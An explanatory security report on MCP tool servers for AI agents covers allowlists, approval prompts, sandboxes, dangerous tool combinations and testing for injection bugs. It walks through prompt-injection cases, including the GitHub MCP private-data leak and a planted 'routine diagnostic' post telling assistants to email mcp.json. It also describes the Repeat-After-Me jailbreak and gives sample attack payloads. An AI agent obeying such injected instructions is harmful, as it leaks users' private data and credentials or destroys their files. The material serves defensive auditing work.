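A tool that runs only commands on a fixed list is still unsafe if a listed command can run other commands or arbitrary code. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-EXEC-02 — Command Allowlisting*, part of a set of security requirements for MCP servers, recommends such a list but warns against including commands that can start others, such as `find`, `xargs`, `env` and script interpreters like `python` and `perl`. Yet its sample code allows `git`, `npm` and `node`, and `node` is an interpreter that runs any JavaScript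 it receives. The sample also checks the command's name but not its arguments. A reviewer who finds this code in a real server should treat it as an open-ended tool. Olchikov's stricter version of the repair uses predefined commands with fixed positions for their arguments.

Human approval is a weaker control than it looks because it depends on people paying attention to each request. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure doesn't show carelessness by itself, since most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. A 2026 Anthropic test is better evidence because it counted only dangerous commands. Hyrax reports that the testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

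Anthropic published these results to explain why an automated classifier would now review commands by default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is a good reason not to rely on approval for anything an agent does often. Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of single prompts. People may judge a whole plan more carefully than its steps, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Approval therefore probably works best for rare and important actions, with a prompt that shows exactly what will happen.

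Sandboxing comes last because it leaves the tool's contract unchanged and only restricts the tool's environment. It can also be laborious, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration. But for a tool that runs hundreds of commands a day, a tight sandbox will probably protect more than hundreds of prompts, so sandboxing should move up one place.

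OWASP treats logging and rate limits separately because they don't prevent excessive agency. They help an organisation notice the damage and stop it sooner.

### The case for one general tool

Some jobs require an open-ended tool. A coding agent has to run tests, build programs and try out code it has just written, and nobody can list those commands in advance. Some developers also prefer general tools to collections of narrow ones. Willison (2025) reports in *Code execution with MCP* no longer using MCP with coding agents, because command-line programs and code libraries achieve the same goals more effectively.

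Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposes that the model write a program that calls the tools, instead of calling them directly, partly because tool definitions and results take up space in the model's context. The model then loads only the definitions it needs. In the paper's example, this cuts the text the model has to process from 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 2,000. It can also improve privacy, because a program can move customer records from a spreadsheet to a sales system without showing them to the model.

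Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* describes a version built at Cloudflare, a network services company. The agent has one tool, which runs TypeScript code in a sandbox without direct internet access. The code can reach only the MCP servers the user has connected. A supervising program outside the sandbox holds the access keys and adds them to each request, so the code has no keys to leak.

A later Cloudflare server uses two tools to cover more than 2,500 operations of the company's own interface. Carey says in *Code Mode* that their definitions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for an equivalent server without this technique. The sandbox has no file system, and the user chooses which permissions the server receives. Carey considers an ordinary shell far more exposed to attack than such a sandbox.

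These designs weaken the case for the rule against open-ended tools, because they limit what a program can affect without limiting what code it can contain. A narrow tool with an administrator's credential could easily do more harm than an open-ended tool restricted in this way. But the restrictions depend on what the connected servers allow. The example server that Varda and Pai use includes a tool that fetches any web address, so code in a sandbox with no internet access could still send data out through that tool.

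A general tool also makes approval harder. With narrow tools, a host can allow `list_records` and require approval for `delete_record`. A single call to a code-running tool may list records, delete some and change others, and the host can't tell which from the tool's name. The organisation then has to enforce its limits where the code's requests arrive, by restricting the credential or adding a check in the supervising program.

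An agent can also save context without a code-running tool. Carey notes that Claude Code can search for relevant tools and load only those, which keeps each tool narrow, although someone has to maintain the search and every tool it finds still takes up context. Anthropic acknowledges that running generated code requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid. Cloudflare labels its development package for the technique experimental and advises caution in production.

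### When an open-ended tool can pass

The MCP Security Standard exempts servers designed to run arbitrary commands from its rule on command lists. These servers must fall under the standard's HIGH-RISK-TOOLS profile and meet level L3, whereas the rule belongs to level L2. The standard suggests three compensating controls: a container with as few installed programs as possible, a system call filter, and rules on which programs may run.

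The exception makes sense because a command list would defeat such a server's purpose. But a declared purpose does not show that the tool belongs in a particular deployment. Combined with the precautions in the Anthropic and Cloudflare designs, the exception suggests these conditions for approval:

1. The job requires programs that nobody can list in advance. A coding agent meets this condition and the mail assistant does not.
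2. The description says plainly that the tool runs arbitrary code.
3. The deployment policy allows everything that code in the sandbox could do, including through network connections and other tools.
4. Passwords and keys stay outside the sandbox, and a separate program adds them to approved requests.
5. A control outside the sandbox stops irreversible actions until a person has approved them.
6. The sandbox has limits on time and memory, someone monitors it, and the operator discards it after the task.

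The third condition requires the most work. Suppose a coding agent runs in a container that holds a copy of one project and no deployment key. It can download packages from a public registry, and a person reviews each change before it joins the main code. An injected instruction could make the agent ruin the copy, which would do little harm. But if the registry also accepts uploads, the same instruction could make the agent publish the company's source code. The operator could prevent this with an internal mirror that only serves downloads, or the system's owner could decide that the code is not secret enough to matter.

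## When are safe tools unsafe together?

A reviewer who approves tools one at a time can still approve a dangerous set. An attacker who controls the model can pass one tool's output to another, or use one tool to create the conditions the next one needs, and may achieve something neither tool could do alone.

### A file-writing tool beside a command tool

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, describe a server with two tools. `execute_command` runs shell commands but rejects any that contain a forbidden string, such as `rm`, which deletes files. `write_file` saves text to a path. To delete a folder, an attacker needs two calls, for example:

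```python
write_file("tidy.sh", "rm -r /srv/project")
execute_command("sh tidy.sh")
```

The second command makes the shell run the file that the first call wrote. The filter checks the command but never opens the file, so it finds nothing to reject, and adding more words to its list would not help.

This is a design flaw if the contract of `execute_command` requires only that it reject certain words, because both handlers then do what they should. It is a bug if the contract requires that the tool never delete files. The set I of effects that the code allows depends on which files already exist, so a reviewer who tests `execute_command` on a clean machine will underestimate I.

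`execute_command` is a poor example of a safe tool because it is open-ended. A careful reviewer would have objected to it even without `write_file`. But a reviewer who had accepted the word filter would find nothing in either handler to suggest that the two tools together defeat it.

Automated analysis can miss the link too. Many analysers follow a program's call graph, which records which functions call which others. Neither handler calls the other, so the graph doesn't connect them. The tools connect only when a model or a user calls them in that order, and no source file records that choice. The first tool may pass the second a file, a database record, browser state or text in the conversation.

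Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impossible. A server with 22 tools has 462 ordered pairs and 175,560 ordered sequences of four different tools.

### How SCAN-MCP looks for chains

Zha and colleagues built a system called SCAN-MCP that narrows the search. It works on one server at a time:

1. It finds the places where the server registers its tools, and a language model proposes a handler for each. The system accepts a proposal only after checking it against the source code.
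2. It extracts a slice of code for each tool, consisting of the handler and the functions in the same project that the handler calls.
3. A model lists the sources and sinks in each slice. A source is a point where data enters, such as a caller's argument. A sink is an operation through which data can do harm, such as writing a file or running a command.
4. For every ordered pair of tools, a model judges whether the first could supply data to the second or create a condition that the second needs. Each positive answer becomes an arrow in a graph.
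5. Ordinary code searches the graph for paths that start at a tool with an untrusted source and end at a tool with a dangerous sink. At least one arrow must carry data, and a path may contain at most four tools.
6. For each remaining candidate, a model drafts an attack and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. The result is a report.
7. For a sample of reports, an analyst carries out the attack in an isolated virtual machine. The report becomes a confirmed finding only if the predicted effect occurs.

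In the example above, step 3 records that `write_file` writes a file and that `execute_command` runs a command. Step 4 can then link the two tools, because the command may run the file.

### Reports and confirmed findings

The researchers collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) described chains. These are counts of reports, not proven vulnerabilities, and some reports overlap. Grouping the chain reports by project version, final tool and type of problem left 6,848 groups. SCAN-MCP also left out 9,654 tools because it could not match them to a handler.

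The researchers measured accuracy on a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language. They ran four other analysers on the same servers and tested every report in the same way.

| Analyser | Chains: confirmed / reported | Single tools: confirmed / reported | Share of reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 19 / 20 | 105 / 130 | 82.7% |
| A language model given the whole project | 6 / 8 | 58 / 118 | 50.8% |
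| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 0 / 0 | 70 / 191 | 36.6% |
| Semgrep (fixed rules) | 0 / 0 | 27 / 141 | 19.1% |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0% |

The last three reported no chains because, as configured, they examined each tool individually. The comparison therefore shows that checking tools one at a time misses chains, but it does not rule out that their makers could extend them to detect chains.

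The researchers also tested whether the 19 confirmed chains needed their earlier steps. Starting from the same clean state and with the same privileges, they ran only the final tool, trying valid, repeated and encoded inputs. The harmful effect appeared in none of the 19. This is good evidence that the harm depended on combining the tools, although a cleverer input might have succeeded.

The 95% confirmation rate can't be assumed to hold for all 8,422 chain reports. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, and none of the 20 sampled reports came from a server with 50 or more tools. Such servers produced 30.9% of the chain reports in the full collection.

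SCAN-MCP also misses real problems. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool problems that SCAN-MCP did not, and the plain language model found 44. When the researchers switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, it reported 96 chains, of which they confirmed 27. The filters had removed nearly all the unconfirmed reports, but they had also removed eight real chains. It is not known how many chains both versions missed.

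### The GitHub case

In one of SCAN-MCP's confirmed chains, a browser tool uploads a local file to an attacker's page. The best-known case of data leaving through ordinary tools came a year earlier and involved GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores code in repositories, and anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained an attacker's instructions. Following them, the agent read the user's private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The leaked text included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

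The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time. Its host, Claude Desktop, prompted users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many choose "Always Allow".

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the demonstration used no bug in the server. Reading issues, reading private files and opening pull requests were all things the tools were meant to do. The deployment's flaw was to give one agent all three powers along with the blanket access described earlier.

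Invariant Labs, which sells agent security products, recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule that stops a session as soon as the agent turns to a second repository. That rule would have blocked this attack, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories. Because it compares only repository actions, it would not stop an agent from reading one private repository and emailing the contents out through another server.

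GitHub (2025) later added a scan for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan helps prevent credential leaks, but it would probably miss private information in ordinary text, such as a salary or a travel plan.

### Chains across several servers

The GitHub chain crossed from private to public repositories but stayed within one server. Other chains run through several servers, and reviewing each server separately will not reveal them, however thorough the reviews are. The servers don't have to be connected, because the host can pass one server's output to the next. The NSA advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the tool has passed a review.

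Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied attacks that need no malicious server. They divide such an attack into three phases:

- **Ingestion:** a tool brings in outside text that contains the attacker's instructions.
- **Collection:** a second tool reads private data.
- **Disclosure:** a third tool sends the data to the attacker.

In one example, a user asks for recent posts about a conference. One post tells any AI assistant to run a "routine diagnostic" by reading the file `mcp.json`, which may hold access keys, and emailing it to an address. The three tools involved search a social network, read files and send email.

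The researchers examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers to see how common these capabilities were. A model and three human reviewers judged the tools from their descriptions, and the researchers then tested the suspicious ones in a real host. They found that 1,062 tools (8.7%), on 370 servers, could serve in at least one phase. Only two servers offered all three capabilities, so checking each server separately would have found very few complete chains. The true numbers may be higher, since about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain.

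The researchers then built ten chains and tried each one ten times. Nine of the chains combined randomly paired tools from different servers, and the tenth used a single server. Private data reached the attacker in 36 of the 100 attempts, and at least once with nine of the ten chains. The other chain failed every time, apparently because its tools, which fetched web pages, read work plans and named music collections, had too little to do with one another.

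Those attempts ran without human approval, so they measure what the tools and the model allow, not how often an attack would get past an attentive user. Results also varied greatly by model. In a further test of one chain, with three versions of the attacker's text and five hosts, all 75 attempts failed against GPT-5 and all 75 failed against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but 53 of 75 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would do.

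Resistance to three fixed texts is also weak evidence of safety, because a real attacker can keep trying new ones. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. A reviewer should therefore not approve a dangerous combination on the grounds that the model will probably refuse to use it.

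Patching one server often cannot fix such a combination. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a classification of 38 threats, groups chains of harmless tools with prompt injection because both require the host to isolate untrusted text. The organisation that chooses the servers can also avoid the combination, and two short rules help it do so.

### Two rules to apply by hand

Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", set out the first rule in June 2025. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all of the following:

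- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally.

The reviewer applies the test to everything connected to the agent together, not to each tool separately. The third item includes any tool that can request a web address, even if it does so only to load an image.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

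- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If the job needs all three, the agent should act only with supervision, such as human approval. The important difference from Willison's rule is "change state", which also covers harm that leaks no data, such as deleting records.

In the mail assistant example, only the repaired versions of `read_message` and `empty_spam` are still connected. The company then adds a calendar server with one tool, `create_event`, which can send an invitation to any address.

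| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Communicates externally | Changes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_message` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `empty_spam` | No | No | No | Yes |
| `create_event` | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Before the company adds the calendar, the assistant passes Willison's test because it cannot send anything out. It already fails Meta's rule because `empty_spam` changes state. Taken literally, the rule requires supervision of a deletion that the employee can undo, which is probably stricter than this company needs.

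Adding the calendar completes the trifecta by giving the assistant a way to send data out. A stranger could send an email instructing the assistant to create an event, invite the stranger and paste a password-reset link from the user's inbox into the description. Reviewing the calendar server alone would not have revealed this, because calendars are supposed to send invitations.

Meta describes three ways to break such a chain in an email agent, each of which removes one property. Letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders would stop it from summarising the rest. Keeping private data away from it would stop it from doing its job, which is to read private mail. The remaining option is to restrict whom `create_event` can invite. If the tool accepts only colleagues' addresses, or asks the employee before inviting anyone else, the stranger no longer receives the link directly.

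Both tools would still change state, however, so a strict reader might say that the assistant still has property C. But in its example, Meta counts an agent that writes only to trusted recipients as having just A and B. The rule doesn't specify how tight a restriction must be to remove a property, so the reviewer has to judge.

An agent may also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and loses the ability to communicate. The switch must be one-way, because if the agent could communicate again, instructions it had picked up on the internet could make it send internal data out.

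### What the rules miss

Neither rule reliably catches the pair of tools that let an agent write and run a script. Suppose the server has no private data and reaches no sensitive systems, but the agent reads web pages. The trifecta is incomplete, and the agent has only properties A and C, so it passes both rules. Yet a hostile page could get the agent to write and run a script that wipes its working files or uses the machine to attack others.

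Willison first welcomed Meta's rule because it covered more than data theft, but he later raised this objection too. In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, he argued that untrusted input and the ability to change state can together cause harm even without private data, and that Meta's diagram wrongly marked the pair as "safe". Meta does warn that satisfying the rule is not enough, and that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

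To catch such pairs, a reviewer can also check whether any tool writes something that another tool will later run or trust. This is a simple version of SCAN-MCP's fourth step. The check also applies across sessions. An agent might read a hostile web page in one session and save a summary, then read the summary in a second session that has private data and a mail tool. The attacker may have influenced the summary's wording, so the second session has all three properties, but a reviewer who treats the summary as trusted would count only two in each session.

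The tools built into the host also belong in the table. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts rather than MCP servers. One test repeated the same request to download and run a file and varied only the installed skills. The models complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials, so the host's built-in tools evidently gave them enough power already.

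Simple combination rules can raise many false alarms. In the same work, Wang and colleagues took 651 skills that had passed individual checks and tested every possible pair against ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data. The rules flagged 22% of the 211,575 pairs. Based on a human review of 200 sampled alarms, the researchers estimated that only about 18% of all alarms were real risks. The rate for MCP servers may differ, but reviewers who find a yes in every column should investigate further before deciding that the combination is unsafe.

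The investigation has to establish more than which tools are present. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) distinguishes calling an unauthorised tool from leaking protected data, and requires evidence of which capabilities the agent used, which data moved and where it went. To test the mail assistant, a reviewer could put a harmless marked phrase in one message and hostile instructions in another, then check whether the phrase appears in an invitation to an outside address.

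## Which implementation bugs turn up, and how are they tested for?

An implementation bug lets a tool do something that its contract rules out. To test for one, a reviewer takes a limit from the contract and sends the tool an argument that would cross it. The argument should do no damage and leave clear evidence. Most of the bugs below are familiar from web applications. The reviewer should run the tests on a copy of the server with invented data, or get the operator's permission to test a live one.

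### Path traversal

The file tools described earlier opened whatever path they received. The fix is to work out where a path leads before checking that it is inside the allowed folder, but programmers often get this slightly wrong. A handler that compares paths as text may accept `/srv/project-old` because it begins with `/srv/project`. One that checks only the path as written will miss symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations.

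To confirm a path traversal bug, the reviewer puts a file containing an invented phrase just outside the folder the tool is allowed to use, then requests it with `..`, by its full path, and through a link inside the folder. If the tool returns the phrase, the bug is real. A tool that writes files has the bug if it creates a new file outside the folder. The reviewer should also request an ordinary file inside the folder, because a broken tool that refuses every request would otherwise pass.

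### Command injection

This handler is meant to check whether a machine answers on the network:

```python
def ping(address):
    command = f"ping -c 1 {address}"
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

The handler pastes the argument into a line of text and gives the line to a shell. A shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of the next, so whoever writes the argument can add a command. The repaired version uses no shell:

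```python
def ping(address):
    target = str(ipaddress.ip_address(address))
    return subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", target],
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

The list passes the address to `ping` as a single value, whatever characters it contains. The first line rejects anything that is not an IP address. Without that check, `ping` could still parse a value that starts with a hyphen as an option.

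A reviewer can test the first version with `192.0.2.1; echo $((6*7))`. If the reply contains 42, a shell did the multiplication. Echoing a plain word would give weaker evidence, because many programs repeat a rejected argument in an error message. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) counts a reply that repeats the attack text as one sign of injection, so its findings need the manual check that Padilla gave the most serious ones. If a tool returns no output, the reviewer can inject a command that waits several seconds and compare response times over repeated calls.

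### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly, such as one to an internal page. This is a bug in a tool described as fetching only public web pages.

The handler should accept only `http` and `https`, resolve the host name to an IP address, refuse private and local addresses, and then connect to the address it checked. It has to repeat these steps for every redirect. Searching the URL for forbidden text is not enough, because the same IP address can be written in octal, in hexadecimal or as one large integer. If the tool needs to reach only a few sites, a list of permitted hosts is simpler and safer.

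The reviewer asks the tool to fetch an internal page that the reviewer controls, first directly and then through a redirect from a public page. A request in the internal page's log is the best evidence that the tool reached it. A checklist from MCP DevSummit Mumbai also recommends such callbacks, using only resources that the tester owns.

Response time is weaker evidence. In one of Padilla's published cases, a tool took 11.9 seconds to answer, compared with a baseline of 0.3 seconds, when asked for the cloud metadata service, an internal address that can give a cloud machine temporary credentials. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service, but a connection timeout might have caused the same delay.

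### SQL injection

A search tool has this bug if it builds its database query by joining pieces of text:

```python
db.execute(f"SELECT title FROM documents WHERE author = '{author}'")
```

A search for O'Brien will fail, because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name and the rest as part of the query. An attacker can use the same mistake to change what the query does. The correct version sends the value separately, so that the database never reads it as code:

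```python
db.execute("SELECT title FROM documents WHERE author = ?", (author,))
```

An error after an apostrophe is a reason to look further. To confirm the bug, the reviewer adds a condition that is always true, then one that is always false, and compares the replies. If the first returns every document and the second returns none, the database is evaluating the argument. Padilla confirmed one case from the size of the reply alone, without reading or keeping any documents.

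### Missing per-user authorization

A handler may check that a caller has logged in but not what that caller is allowed to see. For example, a tool that returns an invoice by number might return any customer's invoice. The handler should look up the invoice by both its number and the caller's identity, taken from the verified token. It must ignore any identity supplied as an argument, since the model or an attacker could put any name there. PortSwigger describes another version of this mistake, in which a server trusts a session identifier as proof of who the user is.

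A reviewer needs two test accounts. Account A requests its own invoice, which should work. Account B then requests A's invoice, which should fail, and finally its own, which should work. Without that last request, the refusal of B's first one might only mean that B's login was broken. The DevSummit checklist also calls for tests across organisations and roles.

The same bug can affect a whole server. Obot is a gateway that an organisation's staff use to reach MCP servers. According to Corgea's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}*, any logged-in user who had a server's identifier could call its tools, even if the administrator had restricted that server to another group.

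### Leaked secrets

If a handler cannot reach its database and returns the error message unchanged, any connection details in the message, including the database password, enter the model's context. An injected instruction could then get the agent to send the password elsewhere. The handler should return a fixed message with a reference number and log the details with the secrets removed.

To test whether the server leaks secrets in its replies or logs, the reviewer gives it a fake password with a distinctive value. The reviewer then causes errors, for example by switching off the database or sending the wrong type of argument, and searches every reply and log for that value. This test will not find secrets that a programmer left in the source code, so the reviewer should search the code and its history too.

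### A read-only database tool that could write

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a tool that had a bug and, in many deployments, a design flaw as well. The tool, part of Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, accepted any SQL query but was advertised as read-only.

For each call, the handler started a read-only transaction, ran the query and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL blocks changes to data inside a read-only transaction. But the handler's database library accepted several commands in one string, so a caller could end the transaction with the first command and delete tables with the second. This was a bug because the tool's contract allowed no changes to the data.

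The patch uses a prepared statement, which can hold only one command. It also closes the connection after each call. Datadog Security Labs also recommends a database account with few privileges, but found that this alone would not have been enough, because an attacker could still change a setting on a shared connection, such as the query time limit, and make other users' queries fail.

The patched tool can still read everything its account can read. If the policy bars the agent from reading the salary table but the account has access to it, the deployment has a design flaw that the patch does not fix. The operator can fix the flaw by giving the tool an account with access to only the permitted tables.

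The history of the fix also shows why reviewers should test the installed package as well as read the source code. A researcher reported the bug in November 2024, eight days after the first release. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but did not publish the corrected version as a package. In August 2025 people were still downloading the faulty package about 21,000 times a week. A reviewer who read only the repository would have seen the corrected code and missed the bug in the package people were installing.

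Other servers have also failed to enforce read-only access. One checked that a query began with `SELECT` but let more commands follow, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-85787* attributes a flaw in an Amazon Postgres server to an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. In a bulletin on another flaw in that server, AWS (2026) recommends a dedicated account with only the necessary privileges, "so that the database itself enforces the boundary". To test any read-only claim, a reviewer should attempt a harmless change to a copy of the database, then look for it through a separate connection.

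### How ToFu turns descriptions into tests

Tool makers write their tools' contracts in ordinary language, so someone has to decide which tests suit each argument. A mismatch between a description and its code may be an oversight, but Ananto and colleagues point out that makers may also exaggerate to get a model to choose their tool, or hide hostile behaviour behind a harmless description. Their program, ToFu, automates much of the search for these mismatches.

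One of the tools they tested takes screenshots of web pages. ToFu handled it as follows:

1. **Reading the metadata.** ToFu collected the tool's name, description and schema. The schema required only a valid web address, but the description said that the address should be that of a webpage.
2. **Choosing checks.** ToFu has 74 security checks, which its makers call sanitizers. Most correspond to entries in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. A language model, GPT-4.1, selected eight for the address. It also wrote a rule that the tool should refuse any address these checks forbid.
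3. **Generating a test program.** The model adapted stored attack values to the schema, producing nine starting inputs. ToFu then built a program that called the tool repeatedly with variations on them, favouring those that reached new parts of the code. This technique is called fuzzing.
4. **Judging the result.** One input was the address of a file on the server's own disk. The tool returned an image of the file and reported success, although the rule required a refusal, so ToFu recorded a violation.
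5. **Checking by hand.** The researchers repeated the call and confirmed that the tool would display any file its account could read.

For tools written in Python, step 4 can be more direct. ToFu has 21 tracers, small pieces of code that record events such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to a network. A path check can then find the actual location of each opened file, without relying on a model to judge whether the call was dangerous.

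The tracers do not work in JavaScript servers, which produced 267 of the 436 candidate bugs in one full run. For those servers, ToFu mostly checks whether the tool accepted an input that it should have refused. This check applies a rule written by a model, but no model judges the individual call. It could wrongly flag a tool that replaces a forbidden path with a safe one and reports success, which is one reason the findings need a manual check.

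### What ToFu found and what it can miss

After removing false alarms and duplicates, the researchers had 253 verified bugs. They affected 343 of 3,405 tools, on 118 of 273 servers.

| Type of bug | Verified bugs |
|---|---|
| Reflected output: the tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection: an argument can forge entries in a log | 58 |
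| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
| Sending out sensitive data | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the total. Their harm depends on, for example, whether a browser displays the reply or somebody trusts the log. The path traversal bugs are probably more serious.

The 10% figure for tools with bugs is probably an underestimate. Only about 1,500 of the 3,405 tools ran in each full test, often because the others needed an account or another service. Among tools that ran, the share would be closer to 23%. On one server, ToFu called 123 tools, and all but one failed at login.

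A tool can still have bugs when ToFu reports none. Three full runs with the same settings each found between 427 and 436 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. ToFu normally spent one minute on each tool, and 22 of the verified bugs appeared only in longer runs, one of them after 70 minutes. The model can also choose the wrong checks. When the researchers switched on all 74 checks for every tool, they found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed, along with many false reports.

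ToFu checks a tool against its description, so it passes a dangerous tool that behaves as described, such as the script runner mentioned earlier. It also tests each call separately, so it would miss a bug that depends on an earlier call.

This kind of testing needs a sandbox because, during the study, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started new processes without limit.

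### Making a model repeat a tool call

Ananto and colleagues also tested whether the model protects a tool from hostile arguments. In an attack they call Repeat-After-Me, the attacker writes out a complete tool call and asks the model to repeat it exactly. The software around the model cannot distinguish a repeated call from one the model decided to make, so it runs the call. They reproduced this in six agent frameworks: LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, AutoGen, Strands and CrewAI.

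The published example uses LangGraph and two fake tools with alarming names. The model had instructions to decline dangerous requests. At first it refused, and although it copied the call into its answer, the call was plain text and no tool ran. The attacker then called the request hypothetical and asked for only the quoted text. The model produced a real call with the attacker's exact argument, and LangGraph ran the tool. The model refused only after the tool had returned its result.

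The example used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the attacker typed directly to it. A current model might not comply with the same prompt, so the example is poor evidence of how often the attack would succeed today. But it does show that an attacker can dictate an entire call that matches the schema, and a handler that leaves checking to the model has no protection against such a call.

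### Servers on the open internet

ToFu ran copies of servers on the researchers' own machine, while Padilla tested servers that were already online. In July 2026 Padilla searched eleven sources, including certificate records and package registries, and confirmed 640 working MCP servers. The scanner tested 414 of them, and Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to maintainers after checking them by hand.

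The scanner flagged far more, including command injection on 38 servers, SSRF on 29 and exposed tokens on 18, along with several other types of problem. Padilla calls these counts estimates because the scanner relies on signals such as timing and Padilla has not yet measured its accuracy.

Padilla also found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) had no OAuth authentication. Servers without OAuth can still restrict access by requiring a fixed key or token. In one scan of 464 servers, 106 (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. Both figures describe selected groups of servers. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first request with an authentication error, so the tested group was probably less protected than internet-facing servers in general. Some servers also do not need authentication, such as one that only provides public weather reports.

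Padilla also counted 687 tool instances that exposed shell execution, and reports that they required no authentication. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and schemas, and one server may account for several. By the deciding question, most are probably design flaws, because a tool called `run_command` is supposed to run commands.

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. A reviewer can't assume that a server that disappeared was repaired, because the same code may return at another address. The study covers only servers reached over HTTP, and one researcher did all the manual checks.

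### Why published rates differ so much

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li et al., 2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers with a general code analyser and an MCP-specific scanner, and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara et al., 2026) found at least one weakness in 86% of 222 Python servers. *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser) used AI models to search more than 19,000 repositories and estimated that between 3.1% and 8.6% contain an exploitable vulnerability.

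| Work | Servers examined | Method | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899, open source | Code analyser and MCP scanner | General vulnerabilities | 7.2% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222, open source, Python | Several code analysers | Any weakness matched to CWE | 86.0% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Over 19,000 repositories | AI models, then manual review of a sample | Exploitable vulnerabilities | 3.1–8.6% (estimate) |
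| Ananto and colleagues | 273 that ran successfully | Hostile inputs, then manual review | Verified bugs | 43.2% |
| Padilla | 414 on the internet | Remote requests | No OAuth | 91.8% |

How a study defines a bug affects its results most. Hasan and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both relied on code analysis, yet their results differ by a factor of twelve. Kumar and colleagues define a weakness as a pattern that could make a server vulnerable, so an attacker may have no way to reach it. Oliveira and Fiser excluded missing authentication because most MCP servers have no authentication, while in Padilla's results missing authentication is by far the largest category.

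The choice of servers affects both the types and the number of bugs found. SQL injection was the most common type in Oliveira and Fiser's work, at 26% of confirmed cases, but ToFu's verified bugs include none. A likely reason is that ToFu could not properly test tools whose databases were missing. ToFu's sample also excluded projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, so it provides little evidence about the least popular servers.

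The bugs found also depend on the testing method. Code analysis can examine a server that nobody can start, whereas running a tool finds only the bugs that the tester's inputs trigger.

Oliveira and Fiser's estimate also uses the wrong unit. They manually confirmed 93 of 2,287 sampled reports, or 4.1%, but then applied that percentage to the number of repositories instead of the number of reports. Their second stage produced just over 15,000 reports, so the same rate would imply about 610 vulnerabilities, in fewer than 610 repositories because some contain several. The true number could be higher, since nobody manually checked the 1,849 sampled reports that an AI model had rejected.

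## What belongs on an audit checklist, and in what order is it worked through?

A reviewer rarely has time to run every test on every tool, so an audit needs a list of checks and a sensible order for them. Several organisations publish checklists for tool servers. Most items cover how developers build a server and how operators run it, and very few address whether a tool should exist.

### The published lists

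OWASP has published three guides. *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) is for organisations that install third-party servers. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate*, an article produced with the OWASP project, reduces this guide to three principles: understand what the server can reach, restrict and validate what it does, and monitor it continuously.

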